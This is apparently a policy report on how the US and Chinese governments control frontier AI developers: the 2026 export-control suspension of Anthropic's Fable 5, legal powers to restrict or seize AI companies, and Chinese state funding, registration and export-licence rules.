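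Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has not published any evidence against it. If the result is right, hackers could get elsewhere nearly everything the suspension kept from them. Some officials also told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour the June executive order, and Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists fear of Chinese access among the reported motives. Officials probably chose a worldwide ban over a few days of repairs more because they had lost trust in Anthropic than because of the jailbreak.

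Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. On 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The heads of several agencies had signed off on the changes one by one, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

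Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. DW reports that Lutnick's letter made lifting the controls conditional on Anthropic agreeing to look for and address security risks. The government therefore got firm promises of the kind of cooperation that was voluntary under the June order.

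### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, examines the two legal provisions the letter cited. One lets the government temporarily control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how a rule about those services justifies a ban on every foreigner, including a Canadian office worker.

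Another difficulty is that it is not obvious that anything leaves the country when someone uses Fable 5, because the user only exchanges questions and answers with a model whose weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

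The government's best counterargument is that remote access could leak the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the export rules don't treat ordinary software this way. Giving a foreigner in America a finished program doesn't count as exporting its source code, even though people can sometimes work backwards from the program to the code.

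Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would support limits on those answers, but to support a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

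The weights themselves are much easier to bring under export law because they are the technology. But ordinary users never have access to them, so a control on weights would mostly affect the developer's own foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that those researchers may include the people the company needs to repair the safeguards.

Under current law, the ban on remote access looks more likely to fail in court than to survive. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had good reasons to negotiate. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a government that could switch off its best products would have worried investors. A legally weak power can still be effective if the companies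 it affects cannot wait for a court ruling.

Asked what would make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they ignored the process in the June order. That makes the order's voluntary testing much less voluntary than its text suggests. Congress could give such a power a proper legal basis, and two members of the House, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

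### GPT-5.6: a delay without an order

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government the models' capabilities beforehand, had limited the launch at the government's request, and had told officials who the partners were. It planned a general release within weeks.

Press reports describe closer control than this. Bloomberg reported that officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), which calls the release the first frontier launch by an American company under a government-managed access list. TechSpot relays a report that the request followed concerns from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The administration reportedly wanted to give the intelligence agencies time to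 find threats before criminals and hostile governments obtained the models.

The government did not announce any legal order to OpenAI. It may not have needed one, since Commerce had just shut down a competitor's best models with a letter. OpenAI may also have agreed anyway, because it wanted a good relationship with the White House and had its own reasons for caution. In either case, officials had more say over individual customers than the June order gives them.

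### Priority orders and secrecy

The government can also use the Defense Production Act to make a company work for it. Under a priority order, a company must accept a defence contract and complete it before its other business, at the normal price. Refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a court can also order the company to comply.

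The Pentagon would have struggled to use this power to get Claude without its restrictions. The rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, so the dispute would have been over whether an unrestricted Claude was a new product. The Pentagon could argue that it wanted the same model under a different contract, while Anthropic could reply that it would have to retrain the model. The appeals court's September ruling might support Anthropic's argument, because the judges stressed that the company builds its restrictions into Claude.

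The act's power over computing capacity may matter more. It allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and he could try to use this to reserve part of a data centre for a government project. That would slow a developer down without the government giving it an order. But the act limits his power to control the general civilian market, and Congress has to renew the act's main provisions every few years. No court has decided whether those provisions cover training an AI model.

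Secrecy law could go further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. A similar law for AI could let the government decide who may work on a frontier model, what researchers may publish and whether a company may sell the model.

No law automatically makes privately developed AI information secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons designs. The president's ordinary power to classify covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, so he cannot simply classify a company's model weights. Congress would have to pass a new law, which would be challenged on First Amendment free speech grounds. Courts have barely tested the nuclear law on those grounds. In 1979 the government won a temporary order blocking a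 magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere.

Secrecy would also cause problems for the developers. Many of their researchers are foreign citizens who could not easily get security clearances, and a model that hundreds of millions of people use is hard to treat as a secret. The law would be much easier to apply to a military model in a closed laboratory than to a commercial product.

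### Seizure with compensation

A 1952 Supreme Court ruling would make it hard for a president to take over a developer outright without authority from Congress. When a strike threatened to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take control of most of the country's steel mills. The court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress had given him that power. Congress had considered granting a similar power in 1947 and decided against it.

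Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has guided courts ever since. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when Congress had opposed it. A president who seized an AI company would probably start from a weak legal position under this test, because Congress let the original Defense Production Act's power to requisition private property lapse in 1953.

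An older law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, which governs the military draft, still allows the president to take over a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote this power for factories that make "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that an AI model is either.

The 1952 ruling does not stop Congress from authorising a takeover. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, and interprets it as early contingency planning. Even with a new law, the government would have to pay, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally market value, for private property taken for public use. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, close to what the United States spends on defence in a year.

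Taking only a copy of the weights might cost the government less. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, and the ruling probably covers weights. A court would then have to work out how much a developer loses when it keeps its model but the government also has a copy. The loss could be modest if officials used their copy only for defence and guarded it well.

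Restricting a developer costs the government much less than buying it. Courts rarely make the government pay for the business a company loses under a temporary rule, so officials could suspend Fable 5 for 18 days without buying any shares. This gives them a strong financial reason to restrict developers rather than take them over, which supports Cheng and Katzke's prediction of soft nationalisation.

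### Would the two disputes lead to a takeover?

The Cairo Review expects government control to grow in three stages:

1. **Visibility:** developers have to report on their models, computing clusters, security and accidents.
2. **Conditional permission:** officials decide who may use certain models, and may restrict particular uses or the release of weights.
3. **Operational integration:** developers do classified work, depend on defence contracts and give the government priority for some of their capacity.

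The essay names four triggers that could push Washington to the third stage or past it, into ownership: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The essay's stages fit the two disputes rather loosely. The essay appeared in June 2026 and discusses both disputes, so they cannot be used to test its predictions. Anthropic had reached something like the third stage first, because Claude was already inside classified systems when the argument over permitted uses began. The designation then pushed the company back out. With Fable 5, the government moved straight to conditional permission before it had any general power to require developers to report.

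The triggers fit better. Military dependence should lead a government to demand assured access and the right to override a supplier, and the Pentagon demanded almost exactly this. But it then gave up Claude, which it could hardly have done if no other supplier had a usable model. A takeover may therefore require more than general dependence on frontier models, and a company's independence would be at far greater risk if the government depended on that company alone.

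Fable 5 fits the first trigger most clearly. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, which made it hard for the company to object when officials doubted the safeguards on the public version. The second trigger fits only partly, because officials knew about the launch but had lost track of who was receiving Mythos. The reported fear of Chinese access resembles the fourth trigger, although The Cairo Review doubts that this fear was the main cause.

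Three of the four triggers in The Cairo Review's essay were partly met at once, which led to an 18-day suspension and a list of promises, but the government showed no interest in owning Anthropic. The federal response to the Hugging Face attack, which came after the essay appeared, consisted mostly of inquiries, proposed laws and the voluntary White House Accord. A trigger therefore seems to make some intervention likely, but it is a weak guide to how strong the intervention will be. Personal trust between officials and a company may matter as much, and it is not one of the four triggers.

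### What a takeover would need besides a law

The government can buy a company or take its weights, but it cannot order the researchers to stay. In 2023, a staff revolt at OpenAI forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive within days of firing him, and a hostile government takeover could provoke a larger revolt. Officials would still have a working model, but it might fall behind its competitors within months without the people who could improve it. Higher pay and patriotic appeals would keep some researchers, but those who objected to military work or could not get a clearance would be harder to replace.

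The government would also put the wider industry at risk. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick end to the Fable 5 dispute partly because a long ban could weaken confidence in American AI as a whole. The Cairo Review argues that customers may move to open models, particularly Chinese ones, if Washington can switch off American models without warning.

Computing is another obstacle, because many developers run their models in other companies' data centres. A government that seized Anthropic would still need Amazon and the company's other cloud providers to keep the models running. It would have to persuade or compel them to cooperate, or take over data centres that also serve thousands of unrelated businesses.

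Developers' dependence on cloud providers also makes lesser forms of control easier. A cloud provider can see signs of trouble and report them to officials, as Amazon did. It can also cut off a customer's computing. The Cairo Review suggests that these companies could become something close to regulators. If so, an official who wanted to restrain a developer might be able to act through a willing cloud provider without approaching the developer.

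## Who builds and pays for frontier AI in China?

Private companies train China's leading models, as they do in the United States, and pay for them mostly with their own profits and private investors' money. Public money goes largely to supporting institutions, such as research institutes, computing centres and investment funds. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, took no outside money until June 2026. A national fund then bought a small stake, and state-owned companies invested far more in the autumn.

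### The developers and their owners

| Developer | Main models | Who owns or controls it? | Who mainly pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Its shopping and cloud businesses |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Its founder, staff and mostly foreign investors | Its video apps and advertising |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Shareholders in Hong Kong, the largest of them the Dutch company Prosus | Its games, advertising and payments businesses |
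| Baidu | Ernie | Its founder, Robin Li, through shares with extra votes | Its search and cloud businesses |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang's hedge fund until 2026, then outside investors as well |
| Zhipu | GLM | A group of founders, with shareholders in Hong Kong | Investors, including several city governments |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Its founders and investors, including Alibaba | Investors |
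| MiniMax | MiniMax | Its founder, Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes | Investors |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern | A public institute under the Shanghai government | The state |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Wu Dao, Emu | A non-profit institute that the city of Beijing and the science ministry set up | The state |

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have the strongest claims to lead within China. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the strongest version three to six months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (陳, *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*). Artificial Analysis, which tests models, found that V4 Pro did not clearly beat its rivals and that Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen were catching up quickly (世界新聞網, *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*). Zhipu's GLM-4.6 came first on an international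 coding leaderboard in November 2025. ByteDance belongs near this group, although it keeps its best models closed.

Tencent and Alibaba also invest in their own competitors. Tencent put 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) into DeepSeek in 2026. When MiniMax listed in January, Alibaba held 12.52% of it and Tencent 2.37%, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot for roughly $800 million, though later funding rounds have probably diluted that share. The start-ups are therefore less independent of the big technology groups than they appear in a list of companies.

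The technology groups can also outspend most public programmes. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the capital of the national AI fund that later invested in DeepSeek. By the autumn of 2025 Alibaba reported that it had spent about 120 billion yuan in four quarters.

The public institutes were closer to the frontier a few years ago. In 2021 the Beijing academy presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was one of the largest models announced by then, though size is a poor measure of ability. Companies pulled ahead once progress came to depend on huge computing budgets and products with millions of users. Shanghai AI Laboratory still publishes capable open models, particularly for science. The state-owned telecoms companies China Telecom and China Mobile also train models,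 mainly for government and corporate customers. None of these organisations currently leads in general-purpose models.

### Has the state bought shares in DeepSeek?

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. He refused outside capital for almost three years. He changed his mind in 2026 because he needed money for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. In April, before the new money arrived, he controlled all the votes and was entitled to about 84% of the profits.

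The first round closed in June 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang himself contributed about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and related investors 5 billion. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the central government had set up in early 2025, put in about 980 million yuan, according to the Hangzhou news report by 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*

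The national fund got better terms than any other outside investor. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The fund bought its shares directly and kept its voting rights.

But the national fund's stake in DeepSeek is tiny. A luggage maker with an indirect holding in DeepSeek disclosed a price in July that implied DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan. If the national fund paid a similar price, it bought around 0.3%, which is too little to outvote anybody. The stake may be more useful as a source of information, because Chinese company law gives direct shareholders a right to see minutes and financial reports that people who invest through a partnership do not automatically have.

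The fund invested much less than it had initially planned, and at one point it had planned to lead the round, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. It is unclear whether Liang resisted a larger state stake or the fund became less willing to invest as the price rose. The valuation under discussion in April was $10 billion, and by June it was above $50 billion.

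State-owned investors took a much larger part in the second round, which raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion. They supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in June, according to figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, cited by 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, which each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan.

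The state's 2% in the first round was almost entirely the national fund's 980 million yuan. Its 27% in the second round was about 28 billion yuan, almost thirty times as much. This money bought no votes, because all 31 new investors joined another partnership, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek and is managed by a company belonging to Liang. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, China Mobile and a CITIC Securities entity each hold about 7.7% of that partnership, so China Mobile's indirect share of DeepSeek is about 1.3%. Liang still owns about 67% of the company, directly and indirectly, by the calculation in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*.

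世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not invest through this structure, and puts the state's share of the round at more than a fifth. Depending on which estimate is right, state-backed investors now have an economic interest in DeepSeek of roughly 4% or 5%. That is close to the 5% of American AI companies that Sam Altman reportedly suggested giving to the state, although the Chinese investors paid for theirs. The real figure could be higher, because government funds often invest in private venture-capital firms, and a list of DeepSeek's investors would name only the firm.

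There is good evidence of who invested in DeepSeek, but weaker evidence of how much they invested. Company registration records list the members of the second partnership, but DeepSeek has not announced the size of either round, and the reported sums come mainly from people familiar with the deals. A stock-market listing would resolve more of this uncertainty. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, also one of its investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies.

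### What the Zhipu and MiniMax listings show

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Both had to publish detailed accounts, which showed that they had very different relationships with the state.

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and became a company in 2019, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Smart Spectrum Announced, “The World's First Big Model Stock” Is Here!* DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* reports that state investors from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments totalling 1.8 billion yuan in March 2025, and that two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, announced another billion in July. Zhipu raised a little over 8.36 billion yuan in all its rounds before the listing, about a third of it from these investments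 if the investors paid in full.

Zhipu's founders nevertheless kept control. They agreed to vote together, and before the listing the group held about 33% of the shares. The state money came from several cities with different interests. Each probably hoped Zhipu would open an office there, hire local people and attract other AI companies. Such investors have less influence than a single ministry would with the same total stake.

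Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that Zhipu priced 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, for a total of about $560 million, which valued the company at $6.7 billion. Zhipu now plans to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

MiniMax is a Shanghai company with a parent in the Cayman Islands. It raised about $1.56 billion in seven rounds between 2021 and August 2025, and its largest known outside shareholders were private: Alibaba, the games company miHoYo, Tencent and venture-capital firms. State bodies may hold smaller stakes, but there is no sign of one on the scale of the cities' investments in Zhipu. The most prominent state investor in its share offer was a foreign sovereign fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which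 The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026) names among the backers.

Chinese law also shapes the ownership of companies in which the state holds few or no shares, such as MiniMax. It limits foreign ownership of many internet services to 50%, which was a problem for MiniMax because it had a Cayman parent and foreign investors. In 2025 MiniMax moved two websites to separate companies that hold the sites' licences and belong almost entirely to Yan. This allowed MiniMax to own its main Chinese business outright.

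Their customers may explain the difference between the two companies. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, which suits banks, government offices and state-owned companies that want to keep their data in-house. MiniMax had a stronger business abroad and more consumer products, so local officials had less to gain from it. But MiniMax is not hostile to the authorities. Yan spoke at a State Council press briefing in May 2026, and China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reports that the company began preparing a mainland listing the same week.

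### Funds, computing power, customers and research

The national AI fund started in January 2025 with registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan. This is the amount its partners committed, not the amount it has spent, and the DeepSeek purchase used less than 2% of it. In March 2025 officials also announced a national venture-capital fund for AI, quantum technology and other fields. They hoped it would attract nearly a trillion yuan over 20 years, mostly from local governments and private investors. Press reports often present such figures as if the central government had provided the whole amount.

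Cities have their own funds. Shanghai announced a 22.5-billion-yuan AI fund in 2024, as part of a 100-billion-yuan package that also covers chips and medicine. Because these funds compete for the same few promising companies, they have an incentive to offer generous terms, but they also help start-ups that have no profits to fund their work. Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue.

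Governments also subsidise computing power, the other large expense. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan to cover part of what companies pay to rent it. Several poorer provinces with plenty of electricity reportedly cut power bills by as much as half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. "East Data, West Computing", the central government's programme to build data centres in the interior, had received 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment by mid-2024. This money had actually been spent, but much of it paid for ordinary cloud computing.

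State-built computing capacity does not always reach the developers who need it. In 2025 Chinese press reports suggested that up to 80% of some newly built capacity stood idle, because local governments had put data centres far from users or filled them with chips unsuited to training large models. That figure is hard to verify and probably describes the worst cases. The leading companies still buy or rent most of their own computing. 陳 reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips by April 2026, and DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly because high-end Nvidia chips had become more expensive.

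State-owned companies and public bodies are also customers, but their purchases cannot yet pay for frontier research. Zhipu is a good test because it sells mostly to institutions and has public-sector clients, including a city transport system that uses its models to monitor buses. In the first half of 2025, it earned 191 million yuan in revenue and spent 1.59 billion yuan on research and development. Even if all of that revenue had come from state-owned companies and public bodies, it would have covered only about an eighth of the research and development spending.

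Public research may have contributed more than these purchases, though its value is harder to measure. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, led the Beijing academy's Wu Dao project and co-founded Zhipu. Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before he founded Moonshot. The academy let researchers train very large models at public expense before private investors were interested, and some of those researchers then took their experience to companies whose models the state does not own.

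### From the "national team" to AI Plus

China's current policy began with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, published in July 2017. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. In November 2017 the science ministry chose four companies to lead national "open innovation platforms": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek for speech.

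People soon called these companies the "national team". SenseTime joined in 2018 to work on computer vision, and ten more companies followed in 2019, including Huawei and the phone maker Xiaomi. The ministry wanted them to share tools and data with smaller firms and set standards for their fields. It did not merge them, buy them or stop other companies from competing with them.

The national team probably did little to change which companies lead. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were already China's largest internet companies, and none of the team's original fields was general-purpose language models. ByteDance and Zhipu were not on the list, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not yet exist. SenseTime and the other computer-vision companies, which looked like the future of Chinese AI in 2019, are no longer near the front. Alibaba is the clearest case of a member that now leads, but its money,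 engineers and cloud business, the country's largest, did not depend on the title.

iFlytek is the best evidence on the other side. A ranking of Chinese providers of large models by 2024 revenue put first an unnamed company whose description fits iFlytek, with 9.4% of the market against Zhipu's 6.6%. iFlytek sells a great deal to schools, hospitals and public offices, where an official title could well help to win contracts. However, it was already strong in speech recognition before 2017, and a lead in sales to institutions is not a lead in model quality. The ministry's choice may have affected who sold AI to the government more than who built the best of it.

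Policy has since shifted from choosing companies towards spreading the technology. The government introduced the AI Plus programme in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council set targets for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% uptake by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are for using AI, so a factory can meet them with a cheap open model, and nobody has to build AGI first. The Cairo Review likewise interprets AI Plus as a plan for using AI throughout industry, services, government and science, rather than only in a single state weapons programme.

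The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction, with more provisions on infrastructure. According to The Cairo Review, the plan provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, and a national system that monitors computing capacity and directs work to it. The agency that oversees the central government's companies is also pushing them to invest more in computing. The national system could put some of the idle data centres to use if their chips are good enough.

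The plan matters most to developers that cannot build their own large data centres. Start-ups and university laboratories may come to depend on capacity that the state owns or rents out, while Alibaba and ByteDance will mostly use their own. Beijing also has reasons to leave the companies in private hands. The Cairo Review points out that a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed private firms' place in the Chinese system, and that government documents express concern about how to attract talent and improve pay.

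## How does the Chinese state direct its AI companies, and does it run a single national project?

State-backed investors own perhaps 5% of DeepSeek, and very few of their shares carry votes, so Beijing must influence Chinese developers mostly in other ways. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". The companies stay formally independent, while officials direct them through plans, funding, licences, procurement and Party channels. Most of these instruments affect which services a company may offer, who may own it and which chips it can buy. There is much less evidence that officials decide what a company trains.

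### Registration before release

Interim rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies to register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers nearly every general chatbot. The rules also require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid producing banned content, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

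Developers test their own models before they apply. Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer asks its model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones on subjects such as China's political system and history. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

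Baidu was among the first companies to go through the process. It presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, though part of the wait was for the rules themselves. Meanwhile, Baidu kept improving the model and let invited users try it.

By the end of October 2026, developers had registered 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps that run on registered models had gone through a simpler local procedure. ABC Color points out that these are not counts of models or companies. Developers registered 133 services in September and October, which suggests the process is now routine for ordinary products. But the published totals cover only successful applications, so they don't show how many failed or how much developers had to change their models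 to pass.

Registration lets the state decide whether the Chinese public can use a service and what the service may tell them, but the company still decides what to train. The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so a developer could build a model with dangerous hacking abilities and use it in its own research without registering it.

### A licence to export weights

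Beijing moved closer to controlling the weights themselves on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large model would need a licence if it passed any one of three thresholds:

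- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this level.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's Ernie 5.0.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public evaluation of overall performance, safety, usage or some other measure.

The ranking threshold could cover a large number of models, because testing organisations disagree and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough. However, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The rule could be much narrower than the thresholds suggest, depending on how officials interpret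 that category.

The commerce ministry also promised that developers who publish their technology, as open-model developers do, would get an automatic licence more or less as soon as they report the export, according to its answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Installing a controlled model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or over the internet would not.

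The Chinese draft regulates the transfer of model weights, but not foreigners' use of a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers. Washington did almost the reverse when it restricted that kind of use for Anthropic's Fable 5. Regulating transfers makes more sense as a security measure, because nobody can recall published weights. But if officials do approve every open release automatically, the rule will give them little more than advance notice.

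Developers must already register such exports while the ministries finish the rules. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 20 November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled.

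The October draft may be milder than what officials first considered. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) in July to discuss limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models, partly because Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed them. Xi Jinping then praised open source in a speech that also called for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against treating the praise as a final decision, because Beijing had not worked out how to balance openness with security and control. The draft fits that reading, since it would keep open releases easy but give Beijing the power to stop one.

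### Party committees and special management shares

The Chinese Communist Party also has members and committees inside private companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's committee has no formal right to do this, so its influence depends on who sits on it and how much the managers want to please the authorities.

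ByteDance set up a Party committee in 2017, with a vice-president as its secretary. In April 2018 regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke app over vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen Party work and expand the content review team from 6,000 to 10,000 people. The committee gave officials a channel into management and someone to hold responsible for political mistakes. ByteDance still chose its own products and technology, and the reviewers checked what users posted rather than how engineers trained models.

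The state can also gain formal power in a company through a special management share. A state body buys a small stake, usually 1%, and receives a board seat or veto rights that an ordinary shareholder of that size would not get. In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed Wu Shugang, who had worked for the regulator, as one of the subsidiary's three directors. Press reports later said that his rights covered content as well as the subsidiary's investment plans and senior appointments.

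The other two directors could outvote Wu on ordinary business, although few Chinese managers would lightly overrule a regulator's representative. The stake is also in that subsidiary, not the parent company. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is similarly small, but the reported terms mention only ordinary voting rights, not a board seat or veto.

### Which chips to buy

Officials can also tell companies which chips not to buy. In September 2025, according to press reports, the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export limits. Several companies had reportedly planned to buy tens of thousands. The instruction helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but Beijing left each buyer to find and pay for replacements.

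The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei chips. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model, which is easier. The attempt reportedly delayed the launch by months. Control over chips comes closer than registration to control over training, because it affects how large a model a company can build and how soon. But it is imprecise, and in this case it may have slowed a company Beijing wanted to succeed.

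### Travel limits and the Manus takeover

The Chinese state's clearest use of power over an AI company in 2026 involved Manus, which builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) on other developers' models. Its Chinese founders had moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta announced it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators began a review in January, and in March the authorities barred two co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

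On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus in a one-line order (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The deal had already closed, and Meta had started building Manus's technology into its products. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI since the current review rules took effect in 2021.

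Meta complied and separated its operations from Manus's in May. Manus's founders and earlier investors, including Tencent, bought the shares back at the price Meta had paid. The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup* reports that regulators would not let new investors join the buyback because they wanted Manus returned to its original state. *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September and then began hiring a team to develop products for China.

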